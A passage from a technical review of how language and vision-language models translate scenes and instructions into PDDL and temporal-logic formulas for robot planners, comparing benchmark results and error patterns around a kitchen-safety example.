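| Gemma-3 27B | 69% | 94% | 90% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 54% | 98% | 82% | 88% | 100% | 0% |

Whether a block is at the top of its column is the hardest question for many models. It depends on all the other blocks, since it amounts to asking whether any of them is on this one. It is also a precondition of every move. InternVL3.5 38B and GPT-5.2 both answered 98% of all questions correctly at this level, and the model that never got this question wrong solved more tasks. (With 25 tasks per level, the gap between 60% and 36% could still be chance.)

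In household scenes, accuracy on "next to", "open" and "reachable" stayed below 90% even for the best models. Merler and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since it is unclear how near counts as "next to" or how far the robot can reach. Models did better on facts with a clearer meaning, such as whether the robot is holding something or whether one object is inside another. Better vision will not entirely remove this type of error, because the engineer who wrote the domain file sets the cutoff for "next to" and the model has to infer it.

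Overall accuracy on the household tasks is hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 answered 65% of questions correctly on the simple tasks, 76% on the medium ones and 82% on the hard ones, while its success rate fell from 16% to zero. Its accuracy may have risen because scenes with more objects have more facts that are plainly false. DeepSeek-VL2, which tended to answer "no" to everything, got 75% right on the medium tasks, one point less than GPT-5.2.

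### Wrong denials and wrong confirmations

Merler and colleagues read through failed episodes and found two ways that a misjudged precondition causes failure. The model can mark a true precondition as false, so the planner rules out an action it needs and may reach a dead end. It can also mark a false precondition as true, and the robot then attempts an illegal action, often repeatedly.

In one example of a dead end, an orange block was at the top of its column, but the model answered that it was not. This left no valid plan, so the episode ended. In an example of an illegal action, the goal was to have two windows open, and one already was. When asked whether that window was open, the model answered "no", so the robot tried to open it.

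Both wrong answers denied a true fact, but one blocked a legal action and the other permitted an illegal one. The same asymmetry underlies the case of the omitted towel, and here it appeared in ordinary test runs.

The simulator rejects an illegal action and leaves the world unchanged, so the robot loses only time. A real hob switches on even if the action is illegal under the planner's rules. A benchmark of this kind therefore scores both a wrong confirmation and a wrong denial as an unsolved task, although a wrong confirmation can start a kitchen fire and a wrong denial only leaves the food unheated.

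### Why the two studies disagree about direct planning

He et al. found direct planning uniformly poor, including in a simulated home. In the home that Merler et al. used, however, direct planning beat the translator by 34% to 5%. The choice of models explains little of this difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.2 and its results matched the overall pattern in each.

The two studies tested direct planning under very different conditions. He et al. asked the model for the entire plan at the start, so one bad action could ruin it. In ViPlan, the model could replan after every step, and an impossible action used up only one turn. ViPlan's translator also got feedback, but feedback helps less when a method needs dozens of correct answers before each move.

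The models also saw different amounts of the scene. He and colleagues supplied photographs that together show everything relevant to the task. In ViPlan, the robot has one view at a time, and the direct planner gets a text description of the rest. This text, along with the goal and the list of actions, helps a lot. Merler and colleagues measured how much by replacing every image with a blank one for InternVL3.5 38B. Direct planning still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same as before, and its success on the simple ones rose from 44% to 64%. In Blocksworld, where the text reveals much less, its success fell from 16% to 4%. The yes-or-no method fell to zero in both domains. The household result therefore largely reflects how well a model can plan from text and general knowledge of homes, and it is little evidence of whether the model sees the home correctly.

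Finally, the two studies used different translators. ViPlan's translator uses a separate question for each fact, which was the weakest of the five designs in the other study. The poor 5% result came from that design in a partly visible home, and a translator that writes the whole state in one pass might do better there.

### How errors add up over 120 facts

An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 answers, and a single wrong one can be enough to spoil it. If each answer is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, all n answers are correct with probability pⁿ. For n = 120 this gives:

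| Accuracy per fact | Expected errors per episode | Episodes without any error |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.12 | 89% |
| 99% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 98% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 90% | 12 | about 3 in a million |

For 95% of episodes to be free of error, a model would have to get about 99.96% of facts right. An accuracy of 99% is mediocre for a planner's input, though it would be an excellent score on most tests of image understanding, which average results over unrelated questions.

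Yet models do better than the formula predicts. A hard Blocksworld task has six blocks and four columns, which makes 84 possible facts (excluding those that relate a thing to itself). At 98% accuracy, the probability of getting all 84 independent answers right is 18%, but InternVL3.5 38B solved 60% of these tasks. Some wrong facts don't affect the plan, and the loop may correct others. A stuck episode also repeats the same questions, so its errors probably have a large effect on the average accuracy.

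Another likely reason is that errors are not independent. Suppose that 95% of scenes are easy, with an accuracy of 99.95% per fact, and 5% are dark, with an accuracy of 81%. The overall accuracy is still 99%, but about 89% of episodes are free of error instead of 30%. The expected number of errors is still 1.2 per episode, but they are concentrated in fewer episodes.

In general, whatever the dependence,

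1 − n(1 − p) ≤ P(all n answers correct) ≤ p.

The lower limit is the union bound again. The upper limit holds because all the answers can't be correct more often than any single one is. At 99.9% accuracy and 120 facts, the limits are 88% and 99.9%, so dependence makes little difference. At 99% accuracy, the lower limit is below zero and the upper limit is 99%, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from the accuracy figure alone about how many episodes will go well.

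When errors cluster in this way, fewer episodes contain any, but the errors can be harder to get rid of. If errors were independent from one attempt to the next, the program could ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Merler and colleagues set their models to answer deterministically, so the same question about the same image gets the same answer, and a misjudged precondition tends to stay misjudged. They tried reminding the model of its earlier answers and of the action that had gone wrong as a result. Success in Blocksworld stayed at 47%, and in the household it went from 4% to 5%. (Checks during execution can take other forms, but this one barely helped.)

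### Training a model to describe the scene

In *Simulation to Rules*, Hao, Fan and colleagues (2025) split this job between a small fine-tuned model and a general-purpose one, GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on 430,000 simulated examples from six grid games, such as FrozenLake, where a player has to cross the ice without stepping into a hole. The fine-tuned model, SimVLM, learned to describe a scene in words and to predict what a sequence of moves would do. GPT-4o gets this description along with the image and the rules in English, and writes both the problem file and the domain file.

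A program then checks the files against SimVLM's predictions. It draws random sequences of moves that SimVLM predicts are possible and computes the share, a, that the files also allow. It also draws sequences that the files allow and computes the share, b, that SimVLM predicts are possible. The score is 2ab/(a + b), the same form as F1. It includes b because files that allowed every move would have a = 1. When the files don't match SimVLM's predictions, for example because they let the player walk into a hole, GPT-4o receives a description of the mismatch and revises the files.

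SimVLM's scene descriptions matched the correct text exactly in 95.5% of cases for visual styles it had seen in training and 82.6% for new ones. A single misplaced object makes the whole description count as wrong, so these figures are closer to the "episodes without any error" in the table above than to an accuracy per fact. Results differed widely between games. In a parcel-handling game, new styles made almost no difference (100% for seen styles and 99.7% for new ones). In Overcooked, a cooking game, the rate dropped from 99.2% to 65.6%, and in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes, it dropped from 74.9% to 51.6%.

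The complete system found correct plans in 70.0% of trials with familiar styles and 54.1% with new ones. When GPT-4o wrote the files from the same descriptions but could not revise them, the rates were 30.7% and 32.3%. GPT-5, planning directly from the image, succeeded in no more than 13% of trials. Because the descriptions were so accurate for familiar styles, most failures with those styles must have occurred after the scene was described correctly.

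The check against SimVLM can miss errors, though. SimVLM described new styles less well, but its predictions about moves were no worse than before. Hao and colleagues explain that the objects it misread often had nothing to do with the moves in the sample. By the same reasoning, random moves that never touch a misread object cannot expose the error. And if SimVLM overlooks a hole both when it describes the scene and when it simulates the moves, the files and the simulation can agree even though both leave out the hole.

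Hao and colleagues also tried two three-dimensional tasks in which some objects hide others. The system succeeded in 92.4% of trials on an assembly task and 80.3% on a task with several robots. With new colours and layouts, those rates fell to 85.9% and 73.6%. These are good results, but each task needed its own 100,000 training examples. That is practical for a factory cell that does the same job all year, but much less so for a kitchen robot that has to handle whatever objects people leave out.

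### Newer models and a single structured answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, both from 2026, did considerably better on some of these scenes. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) had them list the objects first and then write all the facts in one structured output. The format lets the model use only objects it has listed, and only where their type fits, so it cannot produce an ill-formed fact. The prompt includes a few example scenes with correct answers.

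For comparison, Azirar and colleagues also ran ViLaIn, the older system with a separate detector and captioning model, with Flash Lite as its language model and up to two retries. The table gives F1 scores for the facts.

| Scenes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one output | Flash Lite, one output | Flash Lite in ViLaIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Cooking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
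| Tower of Hanoi | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0.85 | 0.70 | not tested |

The two Flash Lite columns use the same language model, so the difference between them comes from the design around it. In ViLaIn, each stage passes its mistakes on to the next. Retries did not reliably help, and for the Tower of Hanoi the facts were slightly worse with them than without. The model gets the planner's error message but does not look at the scene again, so a retry pushes it towards a solvable problem with little chance of correcting its mistakes about the scene.

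Azirar and colleagues conclude that modern models already excel at this task and that the main bottleneck is the lack of systematic search. That now seems right for blocks on a table, but it is too optimistic for the soup kitchen. Gemini 3.1 Pro found every object in the kitchen, with an F1 of 1.00, but got a fair number of the facts about them wrong. Azirar and colleagues attribute such errors to small objects that are hard to tell apart and to static predicates, such as "flammable", which describe things that no action changes and which a model has to infer from a handful of examples.

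They also tested their system on ViPlan. With Flash Lite, it solved 100% of the simple and medium Blocksworld tasks and 76% of the hard ones. In the household tasks, it read the initial state from a text description, so its scores of 92% (simple), 88% (medium) and 40% (hard), compared with the original 5%, are not evidence about vision. It also searched with a simulator instead of a domain file.

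Azirar and colleagues then reran ViPlan's own two methods with Flash Lite, and the original pattern reversed:

| Tasks | Questions: simple, medium, hard | Direct planning: simple, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 80%, 20%, 0% | 96%, 92%, 44% |
| Household | 44%, 48%, 0% | 8%, 0%, 0% |

They attribute the lower scores to the model, which Google built to be cheap. That can't fully explain them, because the same model planned better in Blocksworld than any model in the original study. One rerun with one model doesn't overturn ViPlan's results, but it is a reason not to assume that asking questions generally works better for blocks and direct planning for homes. The evidence for having the model write the whole state at once looks stronger. From the same images of blocks, Flash Lite did better at every level this way than when it answered questions one by one (although only the single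 output came with example scenes), and He and colleagues had found the same with other models.

Some facts are not visible in an image, however good the model is. Kamale and Berenson chose tasks in which an object looks the same at the start and at the end, so that the system needs a memory of what has happened to the object. They test whether GPT-5.5 and o3 can recognize that a fact is not visible, choose a suitable tool, and infer the answer from its output. The soup kitchen needs this too, since a photograph of a pan of soup does not usually show whether the soup is warm.

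## How accurately do language models turn an instruction into a goal or a temporal rule?

Researchers can't observe what a speaker meant, so they measure accuracy on datasets that pair each instruction with an agreed correct formula. Scores range from about 25% to 100% because both the models and the tasks differ.

### Three levels of correctness

A translated goal can go wrong at three levels. Here are four attempts at "Warm up the soup":

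| Goal | Parses | Solvable | Means what the speaker said |
|---|---|---|---|
| (warm soup | no | no | no |
| (and (on soup hob) (on soup counter)) | yes | no | no |
| (on soup hob) | yes | yes | no |
| (warm soup) | yes | yes | yes |

A parser rejects the first attempt because of the missing bracket. The planner finds no plan for the second because the soup cannot be in two places at once. For the third, the planner returns a two-step plan that puts the soup on the hob next to the towel. VAL accepts this plan, even though it leaves the soup cold. Only the fourth attempt is semantically correct.

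He and colleagues used a top level that is slightly easier to reach, because they judged the plan and not the file. A wrong file can lead to a right plan by luck. Suppose the translator adds (on towel counter) to the goal, though the speaker never mentioned the towel. The file is wrong, but the planner can return the same six actions as before. As long as the planner always finishes, the same translations therefore score at least as well when researchers judge the plans instead of the files.

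### How Planetarium compares two files

Earlier studies mostly judged a translation by running a planner and a validator on it. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) objected in *Planetarium* that this method could give a model credit for a solvable file that had nothing to do with the instruction. They built a test that compares the model's file with a correct one.

Comparing the text would not work, because many files describe the same problem. By their definition, two files with the same domain file are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming of the objects turns one initial state into the other, and also turns one set of goal states into the other. A program checks this in four steps:

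1. It turns each file into two graphs, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Every object is a node, and so is every fact. Edges link each fact to its objects and record their order, so that (on b1 b2) differs from (on b2 b1).
2. It settles the easy cases. Files with different numbers of objects, or with initial states that do not match, are not equivalent. Files whose graphs already match as written are equivalent.
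3. In the remaining cases, it completes both goals by adding every fact that is true in all the goal states that the robot could reach.
4. It joins each initial graph to its completed goal graph and looks for an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of the nodes that preserves all edges and labels. The files are equivalent if it finds one.

The program has to complete the goals because a PDDL goal, unlike the initial state, leaves open every fact it does not list. Suppose there are only two blocks and the goal is (on b1 b2). Because there is no third block, b2 must be on the table, nothing can be on b1, and the robot's hand must be empty. A file that lists all four facts therefore has the same goal as a file that lists only (on b1 b2). With a third block, none of the three extra facts follows, because that block could be under b2, on top of b1 or in the robot's hand. The rules for completing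 a goal therefore depend on the domain. Zuo and colleagues wrote them by hand for the domains of stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

Joining the initial-state and goal graphs matters when an instruction is about particular objects. If b1 stands on b2 and the instruction is to reverse them, a file whose goal leaves b1 on b2 is wrong, but its goal graph still has the right shape, a tower of two. The mistake shows up only when the program compares the goal and the initial state together. The program compares them separately for an instruction such as "make a tower of height 3", where any blocks will do.

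The test ignores object names. This is harmless for numbered blocks, but in the soup kitchen, a file that swapped "soup" and "towel" throughout would have a warm towel as its goal instead of warm soup, and would still count as equivalent to the correct file.

### What GPT-4o's 25% meant

Some descriptions in Planetarium are explicit and list the facts one by one. Others are abstract, such as an instruction to turn every tower of blocks upside down. Each model received the description and the domain file. Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. About three in four of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem.

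That result is now out of date, and even in 2024 GPT-4o had not necessarily misunderstood the three-quarters of instructions it got wrong. A significant share of the errors came from models adding object types to their files when the domain file had none. Zuo and colleagues think the models were reproducing other versions of these domains from their training data. When the researchers ignored the types, accuracy rose considerably, though less for floor tiles, which are a rarer example in PDDL teaching material. Fine-tuning helped, but the best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, still got only 34.2% right.

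Still, for GPT-4o, the only two checks that a robot can run at home gave almost no information about whether a file was right.

### Goals from game testers

Two years later, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reported much higher scores. The researchers collected 90 goals from colleagues at a company that uses planners to test video games. People who had no experience of PDDL and had not seen the domain files wrote more than half of them. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

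Their task is narrower than Planetarium's because the model writes only the goal. The game supplies the initial state, and the prompt contains the domain file and a list of all the objects. Half of the 90 goals are impossible to express in their domain. The correct response to these is to decline and explain why, so a model that declined everything would score 50%.

The published rates imply 33 errors in 540 answers. In 18 of these errors, a model wrote a goal for a request that the domain could not express. In nine, it declined a request that it could have translated. One answer had invalid syntax. In the remaining errors, about five, the model wrote the wrong goal for a request that the domain could express.

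The most common and most dangerous error was writing a goal for an instruction that the domain file could not express. If a person tells the kitchen robot, "Warm up the soup, but don't let it boil", there is no correct translation, because the domain file has no predicate for boiling. A translator that writes (warm soup) drops the condition about boiling, and neither the planner nor VAL will detect the omission. An early version of the prompt produced many more of these errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request.

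### Long descriptions and compressed ones

Goals for a game test are short, but *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate translation remains as problems grow. Models received the domain file and a description of 5 to 100 blocks in which every clause corresponds to one line of PDDL. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% accuracy up to 100 blocks. An older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100.

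Qwen's score returned to 100% when a program gave it one sentence at a time, so it could translate each sentence and failed only when it had to handle them all together. In the outputs that Jiang and colleagues analysed, extra initial facts were much more common than missing ones (64% against 14%), the reverse of what He and colleagues found with images. Goal conditions, however, were more often missing (57% of outputs) than extra (21%).

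Jiang and colleagues argue that line-by-line descriptions make translators look better than they are, since people rarely talk that way. A single sentence can describe 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. If the odd-numbered blocks stand separately on the table, the initial state has 15,002 facts. The sentence doesn't give the order of the stack, which the file has to specify. In general, a predicate with r arguments has on the order of nʳ possible facts for n objects, so the file can grow polynomially while the sentence stays the same length.

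They wrote compressed descriptions of this kind for four domains. Even for the best models, accuracy sometimes dropped by more than half, and in some cases to zero. Accuracy held up better in a domain about serving sandwiches. When there were 300 children to serve, Gemini 3 Flash got 80% of the files right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 90%, but neither could complete the task for 1,000 children.

They solve this by having the model write a short Python program that prints the problem file. The best models then made no errors at any size in the main test, and the amount of reasoning they needed no longer grew with the problem. The weaker Qwen still made mistakes, and a mistake in a loop can affect facts throughout the file. In one description, the groups of children are shifted by one place, so that child 1 belongs to the last group. Qwen's program left out the shift, which produced a file that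 still parses and has a plan but puts some children at the wrong table.

### One added sentence

Constraints are harder to translate than goals. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence to each of the standard tasks it used, which were about stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. One addition requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The additions often halved the success rate, and lowered it by about 30% even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested.

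Standard PDDL has no direct way to express the rule about the red and yellow blocks, so the translator has to invent a predicate that records that the red block has just moved and use it in the preconditions and effects of several actions. PDDL3, a later version, has syntax for constraints, but the models did worse with it because they made more syntax errors.

This study is harder to compare with the others because the models also had to write the domain file, working from an English description of the domain and the names and parameters of the actions. A failure may come from a faulty rule about how blocks work rather than from the added sentence, so the drop in success when the constraint is added is more informative than either score alone. The drop was larger in harder settings. With 50 blocks, the constraint cut the success rate of the better DeepSeek models by more than half, and when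 nonsense words replaced all the names, it cut success rates by two-thirds or more.

Huang, Mohan and colleagues judged the plans rather than the files, and they acknowledge that a plan may be right by luck. They found no such case in 20 samples and call the rate negligible. That is too confident, because finding none in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

### What makes an instruction hard to translate

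Models translate instructions much more accurately when they have a fixed vocabulary. The models that translated goals for game tests could choose from predicates and objects in the prompt, whereas a constraint on the order of moves may need a predicate that nobody has defined. For strong models, long instructions are only slightly harder than short ones, as long as each clause maps to one line. Abstract instructions are harder because the model must work out facts that the sentence only implies. To translate "turn every tower upside down", for instance, it must determine where every block will end up.

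The wording of the description also affects accuracy. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compared templated descriptions with more natural ones, because the artificial language of most tests may lead researchers to overestimate the models. It found that the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could write entire PDDL descriptions, but Llama 3.1 could not, even with 405 billion parameters.

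These studies provide the least evidence about ambiguous instructions. A benchmark needs one correct answer per sentence, so its makers tend to remove ambiguous sentences or, like Balyo and colleagues, count declining to translate them as the right answer. But an ordinary instruction can have two readings that both sound right, and this happens easily with rules about time.

### Until the floor is dry

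Suppose that somebody tells a robot, "Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry." There are at least two plausible translations into LTL:

- ¬kitchen U dry: the robot is not in the kitchen until the floor is dry.
- G (kitchen → dry): always, if the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry.

The exact definition of "until" shows how they differ. Write σ for a sequence of states and σ, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true at position i of σ". Then

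σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a k ≥ i such that σ, k ⊨ ψ, and σ, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

Once the floor has been dry at some moment k, nothing that happens later can make the formula false. Now imagine that the floor dries and somebody then spills a glass of water:

| Moment | Floor | Robot | ¬kitchen U dry | G (kitchen → dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wet | in the hall | waiting for a dry floor | no violation |
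| 1 | dry | in the hall | satisfied for good | no violation |
| 2 | wet again | in the hall | satisfied | no violation |
| 3 | wet | in the kitchen | satisfied | violated |

A planner that uses the "until" formula may send the robot across the wet floor, and a validator will approve the plan. The household's towel rule, ¬hob-on U ¬on(towel, hob), failed in the same way when the robot put the towel back.

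The formulas also differ if the floor never dries. A robot that stays out forever satisfies the "always" formula but violates the "until" formula, because the definition requires a moment k at which the floor is dry. If the robot cannot affect the floor, no plan can guarantee such a moment. If it can switch on a fan, the planner may have it do so, even though the instruction only told it to stay out. Logicians avoid this with a "weak until", written W, where φ W ψ is also true if φ stays true forever. Both formulas above imply ¬kitchen W dry, but neither implies the other.

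The right formula depends on the speaker's reason for giving the instruction. Someone who has just varnished the floor probably cares only about the first time it dries, while someone who worries about the robot slipping wants the "always" rule. All of the formulas parse, and a planner can work with any of them.

### Translating sentences into temporal logic

In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) use two small models to produce formulas that are guaranteed to parse. The first model labels the words that belong to each proposition, so that a program can replace them with placeholders. The second writes the formula one token at a time. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next (at most 20, from a vocabulary of about 32,000) and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity,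 so the model cannot choose them.

With 2,000 training examples, this system, GraFT, translated between 99.1% and 99.9% of sentences correctly on three datasets. When English, Simon and colleagues trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, it scored 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%. The datasets have thousands of sentences each but only 39, 188 and 142 distinct formulas, so the near-perfect scores mostly reflect formula shapes the model had already seen. The grammar allows both readings of the wet-floor sentence, so it doesn't help the model choose between them.

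In November 2026, Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zurich replaced text generation with a classifier in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. The classifier has 421 million parameters, small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it predicts whether the instruction contains a place to visit, which place that is, whether it contains a place to avoid, and which place that is. A fixed program then turns these predictions into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

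A catalogue of questions covers only the patterns that its designers thought of. Let E be the event that the translator is able to express the intended formula. Then

P(correct) = P(E) · P(correct | E) ≤ P(E).

Engineers can estimate the two factors separately, then enlarge the catalogue if the first is low or improve the training if the second is. Schön and colleagues built a second version for nested formulas that no catalogue covers. It constructs the formula from the outside in, choosing one symbol for each open position.

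They tested the classifier against five fine-tuned language models that also run locally and two much larger models in the cloud. They counted a translation as correct if a program could show it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Test | Classifier | Best local language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errands with numbered places and objects | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
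| Nested formulas with shapes absent from training | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The catalogue could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas for the errands, so almost all of the classifier's errors there were wrong answers rather than gaps in the catalogue. The rover results are the most encouraging, though a language model paraphrased the commands, and real operators may phrase theirs less neatly. In the bound on the probability of harm, the classifier's error rate on the rover commands would contribute 4.6% to P(T) from the instruction alone, before any error in the facts.

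Current general models still got about a quarter of the nested formulas wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about them. However, GPT-6 Astra ran with low reasoning effort, and the sentences are unusual, with up to eleven kinds of temporal operator applied to five colours.

The catalogue also gives "until" the same meaning for every user. Schön and colleagues translate "avoid until" with the ordinary, strong "until", although the well-known 1999 collection of patterns they drew on uses the weak one. A translator that wrote ¬kitchen W dry would therefore be marked wrong. An engineer can look up which reading the robot will use, but the robot will use that reading whether the speaker was worried about varnish or about slipping.

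### What "kitchen" and "dry" refer to

A formula constrains a robot only if something determines, at every moment, whether propositions such as "kitchen" and "dry" are true. In the theory, a labelling function does this by assigning to each state of the system the propositions that hold in it. Translation research often assumes this function is already available.

In GraFT, a proposition is a stretch of words from the sentence. The system can identify "it" and "the asset" as the same proposition, but it does not connect either to an object. For the errands, Schön and colleagues use a hand-written rule that turns "street 5" into street_5 without checking that street 5 exists. For the mine rover, they use a list of 36 propositions that engineers fixed in advance, including 20 places on the map, eight actions and three sensor readings. The classifier only has to choose from this list, which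 probably contributes to its high score.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this step matters. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has three simulated settings: a warehouse, a set of traffic lights and a search-and-rescue mission. Each setting has a list of conditions that can be true, and the translator must match the instruction's words to that list. In the warehouse, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" should become deliver(bench, loading_dock).

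When the sentences already had placeholders instead of such phrases, the best system translated 100% of them correctly in all three settings. When it also had to find the phrases and match them to conditions, it scored 54.4% for search and rescue, 60.1% for traffic lights and 46.2% for the warehouse. The matching was the weak point, and in the warehouse the best model got every proposition in a sentence right only 13% of the time. These were small models from 2025 and earlier, and some of the phrases are odd ("the glass for alcoholic beverage" is a wine glass), so newer models would probably do better.

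The scoring appears to explain how 46.2% of the warehouse formulas could be marked right when only 13% had the right propositions. Each sentence in VLTL-Bench comes with one sequence of states that satisfies it and one that violates it, and the end-to-end scores are almost identical to the share of formulas that are true of the first and false of the second. A wrong formula can pass this test. For the wet-floor sentence, a natural pair would be a robot that waits for the floor to dry before it goes in and a robot that goes in while the floor is wet. The first satisfies both readings and the second violates both, so telling the readings apart would take a sequence in which the floor gets wet again.

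A robot in an unfamiliar building has no ready-made list of conditions to match an instruction against. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system that builds a list for each instruction. A language model writes a formula whose propositions describe objects, such as near[whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)]. A vision-language model then finds every whiteboard and every green plush toy in the robot's earlier photographs, and a program places them on a 3D map and keeps the pairs in which the whiteboard is in front of the toy. On instructions with complex constraints on space and time, LIMP succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 38% for language models that planned directly or wrote code.

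This ties the propositions to real objects, but it also lets perception errors into the rule. Quartey and colleagues identify misclassified objects as the main source of error in this part of the system. The program also determines "in front of" and "left of" relative to the map's origin, which may not be where the speaker is standing.

One of their own examples shows how easily a wrong formula can look right. The instruction is to bring the toy to the whiteboard and to watch out for a robot in front of the toy. LIMP's formula has the form

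F (A ∧ F (B ∧ F (C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))),

where A is being near the toy, B picking it up, C being near the whiteboard, D being near the other robot and E putting the toy down. The condition ¬D applies only at the moment when the robot reaches the whiteboard. On the way there, it could drive right up to the other robot and still satisfy the formula. LIMP's motion planner treats the area around the other robot as a zone to avoid during that part of the trip, so the actual route is more cautious than the formula requires. Another planner that worked from the same formula could take the shorter path.

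## What goes wrong when the model also writes the planner's rules?

A mistake in the domain file can spoil every task that a robot plans with that file, whereas a wrong fact spoils only one. VAL cannot detect the mistake because it checks plans against the rules in the same file.

Suppose that a language model writes the domain file for the soup kitchen and leaves out the safety rule:

```
(:action switch-on
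  :parameters ()
  :precondition ()
  :effect (hob-on))
```

This time the translator describes the scene correctly. The problem file lists the towel, places it on the hob and marks it as flammable. The planner still returns the four-action plan that leaves the towel where it is, because the domain file has no rule connecting flammable objects with switching on the hob. At step 3, VAL has no precondition about flammable objects to check, so it reports the plan as valid.

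Suppose a robot cooks 1,000 meals, and a towel is on the hob before 10 of them. A translator that overlooks one towel in ten would cause about one fire. If the domain file lacks the precondition that the hob must be clear, the robot would cause ten fires even with perfect vision, and so would every other robot using the same file. The earlier bound on harm doesn't reflect this difference, because it adds 1% to the risk of each task whether the translator misreads 1% of scenes or there is a 1% chance that one shared domain file is wrong. However, a single edit to the file would prevent all ten fires, while a model's failure to notice towels can't be fixed with a single edit.

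Some mistakes in the rules are much easier to notice than others:

| Mistake in the domain file | What the planner does | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| "Put down" also requires an empty hand | Finds no plan, since a robot that holds something has no empty hand | At once |
| "Pick up" leaves the hand empty | Has the robot hold the towel and the soup together | When the gripper fails to pick up the soup |
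| "Switch on" has no precondition | Leaves the towel on the hob | When the towel burns |

### Rules written from a description

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to have a model write the domain file. The model also wrote the goal and received error messages from a syntax checker and corrections from people. Much of the later work has tried to do without human corrections.

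How well a model writes the planner's rules depends on how much the description spells out. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang described the same block-stacking domain at three levels of naturalness. For picking up a block, the most templated version lists every fact that must hold beforehand and every fact that becomes true or false afterwards. The middle version explains in ordinary sentences when the robot may pick up a block. The natural version mentions only that the arm can move the top block of a stack and can hold one block at a time.

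Models did worse as the descriptions became more natural. A person who reads that a block is on top of a stack understands that nothing is on it. The models often failed to infer this and left out the predicate "clear", so the planner found no plan or a wrong one.

Given the most templated descriptions, GPT-4o wrote 64 solvable pairs of files out of 100, and 60 of those led to correct plans. It is encouraging that only four solvable pairs gave wrong plans, but Huang and Zhang point out that anyone who can write such a description already thinks in PDDL's terms.

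### Running the plans under rules that the model did not write

In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes both files from a short English description. It gets the names of the actions but no predicates, preconditions or effects. It can edit the files, check their syntax with VAL and run Fast Downward, for up to 50 steps. It can also call a second model to review the plan, using the English description but not the PDDL. Laule and colleagues withheld the PDDL so that the review would focus on whether the steps make sense rather than how the file is written.

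Each problem in their benchmark comes with a simulator that has its own correct rules, a second set that a household robot lacks. The agent never receives the simulator's results. After the agent finishes, another model call converts the plan into the simulator's action names, and the simulator runs it. The table shows the outcomes for 106 problems in four domains, all with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Design | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan fails in simulator | Plan works |
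|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, an older system with fixed steps | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| Direct planning, no PDDL | – | – | 27 | 79 |

The fourth column counts the dangerous cases, in which the planner accepted a wrong plan. They made up 9% of the plans PDDLCoder found, and 28% when it ran without the reviewer.

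Most of that difference comes from one domain, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. Nothing in the description rules out pulling a ring from underneath another one, and models often wrote rules that allowed it. This is the missing flammability precondition in another form. Without the reviewer the system solved 12 of the 30 ring problems, and with it 28. The same language model solved 29 of them when it planned directly, so it evidently could take account of stacked rings, yet it often failed to write the constraint down as a rule. (Each figure comes from a single run. In the Tower of Hanoi the reviewer did slightly more harm than good, with 15 of 20 problems solved instead of 17.)

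The reviewer's reliability depends on the model behind it. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the planner found 96 plans, 31 of which failed in the simulator.

A few of the nine failures may have nothing to do with the rules, because the conversion step also spoiled about 2% of correct plans. The 95 successes raise a more serious doubt, because the agent writes a new domain file for every problem, and a file without the stacking rule passes if no ring starts underneath another. Laule and colleagues therefore claim only that the plans work, not that the files are equivalent to the correct ones.

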